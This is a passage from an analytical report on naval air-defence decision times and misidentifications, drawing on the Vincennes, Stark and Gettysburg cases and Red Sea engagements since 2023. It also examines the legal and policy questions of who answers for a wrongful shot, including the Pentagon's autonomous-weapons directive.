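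Patriot could also display targets that did not exist. Cummings and colleagues attribute these false tracks to interference between batteries operating close together. They also describe a near miss two days after the Tornado was lost. A US F-16's warning system indicated that a hostile radar was targeting the aircraft, and the pilot fired at the radar. It belonged to a Patriot battery whose own system had presented the F-16 as a threat.

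Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that operators need to understand how a system selects targets, understand the situation around them and be able to question the machine's choice. A Patriot operator who did not know why false targets appeared would not meet the first requirement, even with a veto. Their warning against trusting the machine too much fits Patriot better than Vincennes, where officers trusted their colleagues' reports over the machine's data.

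Extra seconds could have changed the Patriot results if operators had used them to contact someone with independent information, such as a controller who knew where friendly aircraft were. Correct software would have helped earlier, because it would not have given the operators the wrong classification.

### How far inquiries can be trusted

In the three naval cases, the two crews with more time made the mistakes. Stark had about eight minutes between detecting the aircraft and the first hit, and Vincennes had about seven between detection and firing. Gloucester fired in less than 50 seconds. These cases are too few, and too often remembered for their unusual outcomes, to show that less time leads to better decisions.

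Navies usually investigate failures, not ordinary encounters. Fogarty counted 150 challenges by US ships in the Gulf region between 2 June and 2 July 1988. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, and he mentions no missiles fired at any of these aircraft. If crews often misheard heights or misread IFF replies in such encounters without firing, the same mistakes would explain less about why Vincennes fired than they seem to. Bode and Watts also chose their detailed cases because air-defence systems had shot down aircraft by mistake, so those cases leave out ordinary encounters too.

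Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge the evidence. When an officer on Vincennes called out that the contact might be an airliner, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. That now looks like a missed chance to hold fire, but if the contact had been an F-14 and had attacked the ship, investigators might have asked why the captain waited after it came within 20 nautical miles. Independent officers could review the same record up to the moment of firing without knowing the outcome. How much they disagreed would give a better idea of how clear the evidence was at the time.

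The reviewers were not independent. Crist appointed Fogarty, a member of his own staff, and then reviewed his findings. Crowe, the next reviewer, had given the public the first official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with the inquiry's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving, flying faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor. An investigator could therefore use the Navy's data to contradict a senior officer, even in an inquiry run by the armed forces.

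Outsiders still had reason to be cautious about the Fogarty inquiry's judgments. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' recollections, quotes John Buche as saying that the US government was in "full damage-control mode". Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by US personnel. His measurements of height are more dependable than this verdict because they come from recordings he could check against other evidence. The verdict also required judgments, such as whether an officer should have looked at a readout under fire.

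An outside inquiry can be more independent but have less access to witnesses. After the attack on Stark, staff from a House of Representatives committee ran their own investigation, but the officers under formal investigation declined to give them statements. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes the Navy's investigation as more authoritative because it questioned all the participants, while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

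Accounts differ on where Stark was and what type of aircraft attacked it. Iraq claimed that the ship was inside the war zone declared by Iran. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that US tracking data placed it 10 to 15 nautical miles outside, while Sharp's report gives the distance as 20. The National Interest's *USS Stark* describes the attacker as a business jet, but Sharp identified it as a Mirage fighter. Neither dispute affects how long the crew had after the aircraft turned towards them.

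The largest gap in the Vincennes evidence is what the senior officers were looking at when they decided to fire. Navies could narrow it by recording what each officer's display shows and how the officer uses it, during routine encounters as well as attacks. Investigators could then compare a fatal mistake with the many times crews received a similar warning and held fire.

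## Warships under attack in the Red Sea since 2023

In October 2023 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls about a third of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. The United States and its allies sent warships to protect shipping, and their crews have used modern combat direction systems against real attacks for months at a time. TWZ reported that US ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles by the time the Navy disclosed how many air-defence missiles it had used there. Several commanders have said publicly how many seconds they had to decide.

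### Seconds against a ballistic missile

The best-known figures for decision time are for anti-ship ballistic missiles, which climb high and then fall towards a ship at several times the speed of sound. In February 2024, CBS asked Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, how long one takes to reach a US ship after launch. According to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, he replied that the ship's captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down.

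Cooper was asked about flight time but answered with a decision time. He put the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, and the programme put its range at about 300 miles, so a missile fired from its maximum range would take around six minutes to arrive. Commander Justin Smith, the captain of the destroyer Mason, said in the same programme that his crew sees a missile when it is one to two minutes away, and that he then has 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do.

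Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer Carney, gave a similar figure on 20 May 2024 that covers more of the process. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes him as saying that it took 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish". In that time, the crew had to work out whether the missile was coming towards them and whether their weapons could reach it, and make sure nobody was on deck.

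| Speaker | Time | Counted from | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 9 to 15 seconds | Not stated | The captain's decision |
| Captain of Mason | One to two minutes | Detection | The missile's arrival |
| Captain of Mason | 9 to 15 seconds | Some point after detection | The captain's decision |
| Captain of Carney | 9 to 20 seconds | Apparently detection | The ship's response |

Carney's 9 to 20 seconds includes some of what the decision-time formula counts as reaction time, so its officers had less than that for judgment alone. The interceptor from the earlier worked example gives a rough check on Mason's figures. If the crew wants to stop the missile 20 km away and needs 10 s to react, they have 13 s to decide when they see it one minute out and 73 s when they see it two minutes out. The captain's 9 to 15 seconds fits the shorter warning better, but it could also fit the longer one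 if he wanted to stop the missile further out or leave time for a second shot.

Robertson's questions did not include whether the object was friendly. No airliner or friendly jet falls towards a ship at 3,000 miles an hour, so a precise track is nearly enough to identify a ballistic missile. A crew may therefore make a sound decision about one in 15 seconds, which would be far too little time to resolve doubts about an approaching jet.

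### Cruise missiles, drones and a last-ditch gun

Neither captain gave a figure for cruise missiles or drones. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* says that Mason's crew often had only seconds to decide about a drone or a ballistic missile, but a drone is much slower. At an illustrative 50 m/s, a drone would take about nine minutes to cover the 27.7 km from the radar horizon in the earlier example. The crew would have only seconds if they detected it late or were busy with other targets.

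A drone's target may be hard to determine. Correll (2023), in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*, reports that Mason shot down an attack drone heading towards it, although officials were not sure that the ship was the target. The crew did not need to know the drone's target to defend themselves.

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx close-in gun shot it down. A senior defence official confirmed this to Military Times (2024) but would not say why the crew had needed the gun when the ship carried much longer-range weapons. Even a subsonic missile would reach the ship from a nautical mile away in about 6 s.

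Jan van Tol, a retired US Navy captain, suggested to Military Times that the missile might have flown so low that the crew detected it late. That could have left them almost no time to judge. He also thought the crew might have fired at it earlier and missed. In that case, they had identified the missile and decided to fire well before the gun fired, so the close call would be weak evidence about decision time.

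### Rehearsal, delegation and new tactics

A crew with 15 seconds cannot discuss its options, so it has to do most of its thinking beforehand. *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (Stancy) quotes Robertson as saying that his sailors carried out their pre-planned responses and that their actions became instinctive. They had practised these responses before the deployment, but not every sailor knew what to expect. In *USS Carney* (Rooney, 2024), a radar technician says he had never heard the order to clear the weather decks until 19 October 2023, when the ship fired missiles immediately afterwards.

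During that first fight, Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles in ten hours. That is an average of one every 32 minutes, although several may have arrived together. The ship went on to carry out 51 engagements in about six months. Robertson said the crew was most anxious after the first one because they had not yet learned the pattern of the attacks.

Crews who knew the pattern of Houthi attacks could sometimes prepare before a missile was in the air. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded a carrier strike group in the Red Sea, told CBS that his ships would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and then come under attack 5 or 10 minutes later. That is far longer than any captain's decision time, and a crew could use it to staff every console, call the captain and check which friendly aircraft were nearby. But a crew that expects an attack may also be quicker to mistake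 a friendly aircraft for an attacker, as the doctors who advised the Vincennes inquiry warned.

The captains described their own part in the decision differently. Mason's captain spoke of the 9 to 15 seconds as his own time to decide, while Robertson stressed that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers. A ship that can come under attack at any hour for months probably needs both the captain and his delegates to be able to make the decision, since the captain has to sleep. When a delegate decides, the captain has exercised his judgment earlier, by writing the orders and choosing who may act for him.

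Crews also changed their tactics to save missiles. Robertson's crew found that some targets flew predictably enough to shoot down with the ship's five-inch gun. The gun has a shorter range than the missiles, so a crew that uses it against a slow drone has more time to identify the target but fewer chances to fire again after a miss.

The Navy revised its software and training based on what it learned in the fighting. Officials told TWZ that more than 30 surface warships had taken part and that the Navy had found faults in the Aegis software. The Navy's surface warfare training organisation began 15 initiatives after the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American jets, the most serious misidentification of the campaign.

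### The night of 21–22 December 2024

Gettysburg, the most modern ship of its class, was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes it as the first Ticonderoga-class cruiser to go through a deep modernisation, which included major upgrades to its air defences.

The crew had little practice in that role with that carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of supply ships had cut a pre-deployment exercise from ten days to two. Gettysburg did not help plan the carrier's 21 December air strikes on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

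Air Force Times gives the most complete timeline from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The times of the shots are in GMT, three hours behind local time, and the earlier times appear to be in GMT too.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches the strikes |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The Link 16 data link is down |
| Later in the evening | The Houthis attack sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to air defence |
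| Before the shots | The jets return; Gettysburg changes its watch and reduces its radar coverage so that a helicopter can land |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at an F/A-18; the strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile; a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| By 23:26 | Gettysburg fires at another F/A-18 |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to hold or cease fire |

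*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night. The decision to reassign the strike jets surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to express concern. As the jets flew back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers aboard the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Anyone who believed that would tend to assume that an aircraft still approaching was hostile.

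The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the missile leave the ship and thought it was aimed at a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, then a missile coming for them, and accelerated away. They said it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this missile deactivated before impact. If someone aboard Gettysburg disabled it, that was a successful human intervention, but the jet's crew saw its motor burn out first, which is equally consistent with an ordinary miss.

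### The evidence that the jets were friendly

According to The Washington Times, the investigation found "multiple data points" from which the watch team should have recognised that the jets were friendly. The strike group's lawyer recognised friendly symbols in the same minute that Gettysburg fired, so the correct identification was available within the group. The jets were also returning to the carrier they had left that evening.

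Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail in his account for Station HYPO. He wrote it before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources. He says one Gettysburg operator had received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the first jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it an incoming missile.

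Eyer writes that a different operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer system. He adds that someone aboard the carrier said on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for others to notice. The Navy later confirmed faults in IFF and in the Link 16 messages that give an aircraft's position and identity. This confirmation makes Eyer's general explanation more credible, but the stuck report and the unnoticed radio call still rest on his account.

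Eyer also says that Aegis automatically interrogates a target before launching a missile and will not fire if it receives a valid encrypted reply. If so, Aegis had a final check that did not depend on anyone's judgment. But he believes software faults were holding up encrypted IFF replies, data-link identities and reports of radar emissions in the same part of Aegis, so the automatic check could fail along with the crew's displays.

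A shared fault like this can make several safeguards much weaker than they look. In a hypothetical system, each of three kinds of message fails to arrive one time in 20. If the failures are independent, all three will be missing once in 8,000 cases, but if a single fault causes all the failures, all three will be missing once in 20.

### What the equipment did and what people ordered

The investigation attributes both launches to the captain's decisions, and press accounts of it do not describe any automatic firing. The table shows what the equipment and the people each contributed at every step.

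| Step | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Gettysburg's radar coverage was reduced for a time, and the carrier's E-2D radar aircraft had a radar fault | The crew reduced the coverage to land a helicopter |
| IFF | It showed old replies, did not always display encrypted ones and did not match some replies to tracks | Crew members knew of frequent faults, but the new watch did not know about the current one |
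| Data link | It performed badly for weeks and failed repeatedly | The crew expected it to work |
| Identification | The jets appeared as unknown | The watch team believed they were cruise missiles |
| Firing | The system launched and guided the missiles | The captain decided to engage |
| Stopping | The radio carried a call to stop | People missed or ignored calls to cease fire |

The change of watch made the IFF fault much more dangerous because the new team did not know to discount a missing reply. A one-sentence warning at the handover could have prevented this.

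The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the causes as too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary omits the faulty equipment, but the investigation itself lists the IFF and data-link problems. The Navy told TWZ that it had since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis.

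Both explanations can be true, because a crew that questioned its displays might have caught the faults. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, except that the crew seems to have gone beyond what the system displayed. It showed the jets as unknown, and people judged them to be cruise missiles.

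Fatigue may have made that step easier. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation, says investigators considered fatigue a possible factor. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the strike group had spent several hours defending itself. If Calfee and Rowe's simulation is right about fatigue, a tired watch team might not have looked slow to its supervisors.

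### Whether the crew had enough time

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shooting. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. By the time of that launch, at most about a minute after the first, someone had already called over the radio for the firing to stop.

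The finding is about the whole strike group, and no one person had all the information. If Eyer is right, one sailor had seen the IFF reply, another had recognised the jet's radar, and a third, on the carrier, knew the jet was friendly. Word from any one of them would have been enough for the captain. More decision time would have helped only if somebody had used it to pass on what they knew.

The watch team also thought they had less time than they did, because the jets were wrongly labeled as cruise missiles. A crew can wait indefinitely when a friendly jet approaches, but the subsonic missile in the earlier example leaves at most 82 s between crossing the horizon and reaching the last range at which the crew can fire. Faster processing could not have removed this false deadline, because it came from the wrong label.

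A navy could reduce this problem by requiring crews to check a track's earlier labels before they fire. If the track was labelled friendly or unknown five minutes earlier, or has just reappeared after a gap in radar coverage, the display could show this beside the recommendation. An officer would need only a few seconds to read it. Eyer says an operator received the first jet's IFF reply before the radar lost the jet, and if that is right, this check would have helped.

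### Precise tracks without an identity

Gettysburg's radar and missiles were accurate enough to destroy the first jet and bring a missile within a few dozen metres of the second. This accuracy made it easier to act on the misidentification, though it did not cause it. With a less accurate track, the crew might have had to wait for more radar measurements, and someone might have corrected the identification in the meantime, but the same delay could have been fatal if the target had been a missile.

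The gap in radar coverage may have made the jets look more like missiles. When radar has tracked an aircraft since take-off, the crew can see where it came from, but an aircraft that appears suddenly at short range looks like a missile that has just come over the horizon. Aboard Gloucester in 1991, the place where a contact first appeared may have helped an officer recognise a real missile. The same clue could have misled Gettysburg's watch team, because the ship itself had created the gap.

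A precise track could also have provided evidence against the missile label, but only if the crew used speed for identification as well as aiming. A Super Hornet lands on a carrier at roughly 70 m/s, about a quarter of the speed of the subsonic missile in the earlier example. An accurate speed should have raised doubts if the jets had already slowed to land, but it would have fitted the wrong label better if they were still flying fast.

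Gettysburg misidentified three jets, firing at two and tracking the third as a target. The same faults and mistaken belief that all friendly aircraft had landed applied to all three, so the second and third contacts did not confirm that the first was a missile. But several unknown contacts approaching together could easily have looked like an attack to a watch team expecting a Houthi raid.

The case of the third jet may provide the most useful evidence about decision time. The extra minute may have saved the crew by giving someone time to recognise the mistake, or the crew may have survived by luck, because the ship had lost the track or the jet was out of range.

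### Other near misses and the fighting of 2026

Like Gettysburg, a German warship in the Red Sea mistook an American aircraft for an enemy. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 the ship fired at a US MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and attack drone, but its missiles did not reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. Technical faults also played a part aboard Gettysburg, where they helped cause the misidentification.

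Such cases can take a long time to become public. The first US statement about Gettysburg mentioned only the jet that the ship shot down. The Navy did not disclose the shot at the second jet and the targeting of the third until it published its investigation almost a year later. By then, aircrew had shared accounts of the incident with squadron mates, and a third party had posted those accounts on social media. Air Force Times reports that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent a repetition. The Navy might never have published an investigation if no jet had been lost, so there have probably been more near misses than are publicly known.

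A reliable error rate cannot be calculated from the available figures. Two shots at friendly jets against more than 400 engagements of Houthi weapons would give a rate of about one wrongful shot in 200, but the engagements include some by aircraft and submarines, and the count of wrongful shots leaves out undisclosed mistakes. Measuring how well crews identify aircraft would also require the number of friendly and civilian aircraft they correctly left alone, which could be many thousands.

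US destroyers faced heavier attacks in 2026, during the war with Iran. The Navy credits the destroyer Spruance with shooting down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). The crew of the destroyer Frank E. Petersen Jr. fought off scores of Iranian missiles and drones, according to *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026).

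On 7 May, Iranian forces combined missiles, drones and small boats in an attack on three destroyers, including Mason, that were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The US military said that no ship was hit (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*). The attack was closer to the mass raid that van Tol thought the Houthis had not yet managed in early 2024, when most interceptions involved one or two targets at a time. A captain facing such an attack may have to delegate some decisions or let the system make them.

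The two sides sometimes disagree about whether a ship was even hit. Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed in September to have hit two US destroyers with ballistic missiles. US commanders had denied similar Iranian claims in the spring. Outsiders can sometimes check a claimed hit against photographs of the ship, but they have no comparable way to check how long its crew had to decide, because the recordings that would show it are classified.

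## What law and courts say about who answers

The law can hold four parties responsible for a wrongful shot: the person who fired, the commander, the state and the company that built the combat direction system. The legal tests differ, so the state can be held responsible even if an officer is cleared on the same facts.

| Party | What a prosecutor or claimant must prove | Where the question usually goes |
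|---|---|---|
| The person who fires | Intent or recklessness for a war crime; neglect for many military offences | A court martial |
| The commander | His own neglect, or a subordinate's crime that he should have prevented or punished | A superior officer or a court martial |
| The state | That the act was the state's and breached an obligation it owed | Negotiation or an international court |
| The maker | That a defect in the product caused the harm | A civil court |

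### The person who fires

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, it is a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. A mistake of fact is a defence if it removes that intent, so an officer who fires at an airliner in the honest belief that it is an F-14 has not committed this crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in its Galić judgment (2003), which accepted recklessness but not negligence. An officer might be reckless if he knew that his IFF interrogator had failed and still treated an aircraft's failure to reply as proof that it was hostile.

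Military law also covers lesser faults. The US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, which includes failing to take the care that a reasonably careful person would take in the same post. A court-martial could convict a sailor who ignored an altitude readout, even if he sincerely believed the aircraft was attacking. A sailor who closes the firing switch on the captain's order has a further defence under US law, unless he knew the order was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known.

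### Checks that are feasible in seconds

The main treaty rule on checking targets is Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call the attack off if they learn that it isn't. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so these duties also apply when a ship fires in self-defence.

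Most of the protocol's detailed rules concern attacks that may harm civilians on land. For fighting at sea and in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual (1994), a restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval experts, is more specific. It calls for all feasible measures to find out whether an object is a military target, and it generally protects airliners in ordinary service. The manual isn't a treaty, and the United States never ratified the protocol. But the US accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

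What is feasible depends on the time available. In the worked example, the slower system left its crew 22 s to judge a subsonic missile, and the faster one left 72 s. If a radio call to another ship takes 30 s, only the second crew could be at fault for not making it. The law can therefore demand more of a crew with a faster system, unless the captain has a good reason to use the extra time for a second shot.

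Other precautions can be taken before a target appears. Under the San Remo Manual, states should keep warships continuously informed of civil air routes, flight plans, radio channels and transponder codes. A captain who sails without that information can't excuse himself by pointing to the last 15 seconds. For automatic fire, the captain makes most of the decision when he writes and activates the firing rule, so most of the verification has to happen then too. Whoever supervises the system must still stop it if a mistake becomes apparent in time.

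These rules protect civilians, not a navy's own pilots, so Gettysburg's shots at American jets raise questions of military discipline more than of the law of armed conflict.

### Judging an honest mistake

Courts judge the person who made a decision by the facts as they appeared at the time. In the best-known precedent, from 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly destroying northern Norway, though it convicted him on other charges. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. The tribunal held that he could honestly, though mistakenly, have concluded from what he knew that the destruction was necessary.

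A commander can honestly believe a target is lawful and still fail in the duty to verify it. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that commanders must decide using the information reasonably available to them at the time. That information includes facts an officer could have learned but didn't.

The captain of Vincennes may honestly have believed the reports that the aircraft was descending, but his crew could have checked its height in seconds. He could therefore be innocent of any crime even though the crew as a whole failed to take a feasible precaution.

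### The commanding officer's duty

US Navy Regulations make a commanding officer absolutely responsible for his command, except where a competent authority has relieved him of that responsibility. He may delegate authority, but he remains responsible for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command. A captain who lets the tactical action officer or an automatic mode decide is still responsible for the result.

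The captain's "absolute" responsibility means that he must account to his superiors for everything the ship does, and they can remove him if they lose confidence in him. But a court martial can convict him of an offence only with proof of fault, such as neglect of duty.

Under the separate international law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable if he had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes, knew or should have known about them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine does not fit a mistaken shot well, because if the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the captain to prevent, and a machine cannot commit one. A prosecutor would have to charge the captain for his own conduct, such as leaving an automatic mode active beside a busy air lane.

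A British captain works under similar discipline but stronger international rules. The Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently, much like the US offence of dereliction. But Britain has joined the protocol, so Article 57 binds it as treaty law. It has also joined the International Criminal Court, which could try a British officer for a war crime if Britain was unwilling or unable to do so. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a UK Ministry of Defence policy paper, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That standard does not rule out an automatic mode against missiles, and it does not guarantee a captain any minimum time to veto an attack.

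### Discipline after Stark, Vincennes and Gettysburg

The three best-documented American cases ended very differently for the officers involved.

| Ship | What went wrong | Recommendation or finding | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | The crew failed to defend the ship, and 37 sailors died | The investigators recommended courts martial for the captain and the tactical action officer | Both received letters of reprimand and left the Navy; the executive officer received a milder letter of admonition |
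| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew shot down an airliner, killing 290 people | General Crist wanted a letter of censure for the captain's air-warfare adviser | None; the defense secretary decided against the letter |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The crew fired at two friendly jets and destroyed one | The investigation blamed the captain's decision to fire | Press accounts of the investigation report no court martial |

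The captain of Vincennes completed his time in command and in 1990 received the Legion of Merit for it, with a citation that did not mention the airliner. Because the Navy ended the careers of two officers who had held fire for too long but decorated one who had fired at the wrong aircraft, a later captain might conclude that firing is safer for his career.

The faults were not equal, though, because Stark's crew left defences unattended while the aircraft approached, whereas the Vincennes crew made its mistakes during a gun battle. Three cases are too few to show whether the Navy was responding to this difference or generally prefers captains who shoot.

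The Navy can act quickly. It removed the captain of Gettysburg's carrier, Harry S. Truman, about a week after the carrier collided with a merchant ship near Port Said in February 2025. A collision leaves visible damage and little doubt about which ships were involved, but investigators of a disputed identification must analyse recordings and software, which takes much longer. The Navy published its investigation of Gettysburg almost a year after the ship fired.

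### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The current Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, was issued in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 version said "human operator", but Sari (2026) points out that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no difference. Aegis in automatic mode meets the definition even when an officer is watching and ready to stop it.

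The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive sets no minimum time for that judgment, so a captain with 15 seconds to veto firing cannot tell from it whether that is enough.

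New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend crewed ships are exempt from this review under three conditions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023): an operator must supervise the weapon, the targets must be materiel (equipment, not people), and the purpose must be to stop time-critical or saturation attacks. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review.

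In military usage, materiel includes aircraft, so the exemption appears to cover a weapon that can shoot down a crewed jet. The exemption also became broader in 2023, when the Department of Defense replaced its 2012 text, which covered "onboard defense of manned platforms", with a version that adds networked defence. A ship that fires automatically at a target another ship is tracking would probably qualify, although the officer supervising the launcher might know little about how the other crew identified the target.

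Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. More transparency would do little for the victim of a mistaken shot by a ship. Systems used for ship defence can be exempt from the senior review, and the Pentagon's directive is internal policy that gives outsiders no right to compensation.

In December 2026 the 2023 directive still appeared to be the latest public version, though a replacement was overdue. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president had told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum from the same month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. That deadline passed in early September.

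The Pentagon may have changed its rules in April 2026, when it approved a new targeting doctrine that it did not release. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the doctrine as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Ships in automatic mode have worked that way for decades, although they follow written rules instead of learned ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but for a ship in automatic mode, that is true only if activating a firing rule counts as being in the loop.

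Some of the dispute is over what "autonomous weapons" means, which is why Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. Congress may also write its own rules. In 2026, a Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but that approval does not make them law.

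### Iran's claim against the United States

A state answers for what its armed forces do. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is responsible if the conduct was its own and breached an international obligation. Nobody has to identify a guilty officer unless the obligation itself depends on intent. A warship's missile launch is an act of the state whether the system fires in automatic mode or the captain gives the order.

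An honest mistake may also protect a state less than it protects an officer. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the International Court of Justice considered US attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. It held that the requirement that self-defence be necessary is strict and objective, with no room for discretion. On that view, Iran could have argued that shooting down an airliner that threatened nobody was unnecessary, whatever the ship's crew believed. The court has never decided whether a mistaken identification can meet this requirement.

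Iran had brought its claim over Flight 655 to the same court in May 1989. It relied on two aviation treaties, the Chicago Convention on international air travel and the Montreal Convention against attacks on civil aircraft. It later added a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. In 1991 the US objected that none of the treaties gave the court jurisdiction. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on that objection, and Iran withdrew the case.

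The US agreed to pay $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the families of 248 Iranian victims. The rest settled unrelated financial claims. Families received $300,000 for a victim who had earned wages and $150,000 for one who had not. The US expressed deep regret but did not admit liability. It described the money for the families as an ex gratia payment, meaning one made without legal obligation.

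Iraq had also paid about $27 million for the deaths of the 37 sailors killed in its attack on Stark. That is roughly $740,000 each, about three times the average of $249,000 for the Iranian victims. Neither payment followed a court's finding of fault, so the difference reflects negotiation and methods of valuing lost earnings more than any legal judgment about which attack was worse.

### Suits against the government and the builders of Aegis

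Relatives of the passengers also sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis in American courts. In Nejad v. United States (1989), a federal district court in California dismissed one of these suits. It held that the decision to fire raised a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. It also dismissed the claims against the companies, partly because a trial would have exposed military secrets.

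In Koohi v. United States (1992), the federal appeals court for the region disagreed, holding that judges can decide whether a military operation wrongfully injured civilians, particularly when the claimants want only money and not an order directing the armed forces. The relatives still lost, because the law that allows people to sue the US government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat "during time of war". The court held that the American clashes with Iranian forces in the Gulf counted as a time of war even without a declaration.

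The judges gave three reasons why Congress would want this exclusion. Sailors should not have to worry about being sued while they make life-or-death decisions in battle. War harms so many innocent people that compensating only the victims of American negligence would make little sense. And few Americans would want to punish their own forces for harm done while defending themselves. The exclusion applied whether the crew had acted carefully or carelessly, and the result would have been the same even if they had attacked the airliner deliberately.

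The court extended this protection to the companies. It reasoned that armed forces in authorised combat owe no duty of care to the people they direct force at, and that a suit against the weapon's manufacturer would create that duty indirectly. The relatives therefore had no chance to prove that the Aegis displays were defective.

The court's first reason is much weaker for companies than for crews. An engineer who decides whether the large screens should show an aircraft's height has months to think and is not under fire. Liability might make him more careful without making any captain hesitate. The second reason applies about equally to both, because the victims are the same people whichever defendant they sue.

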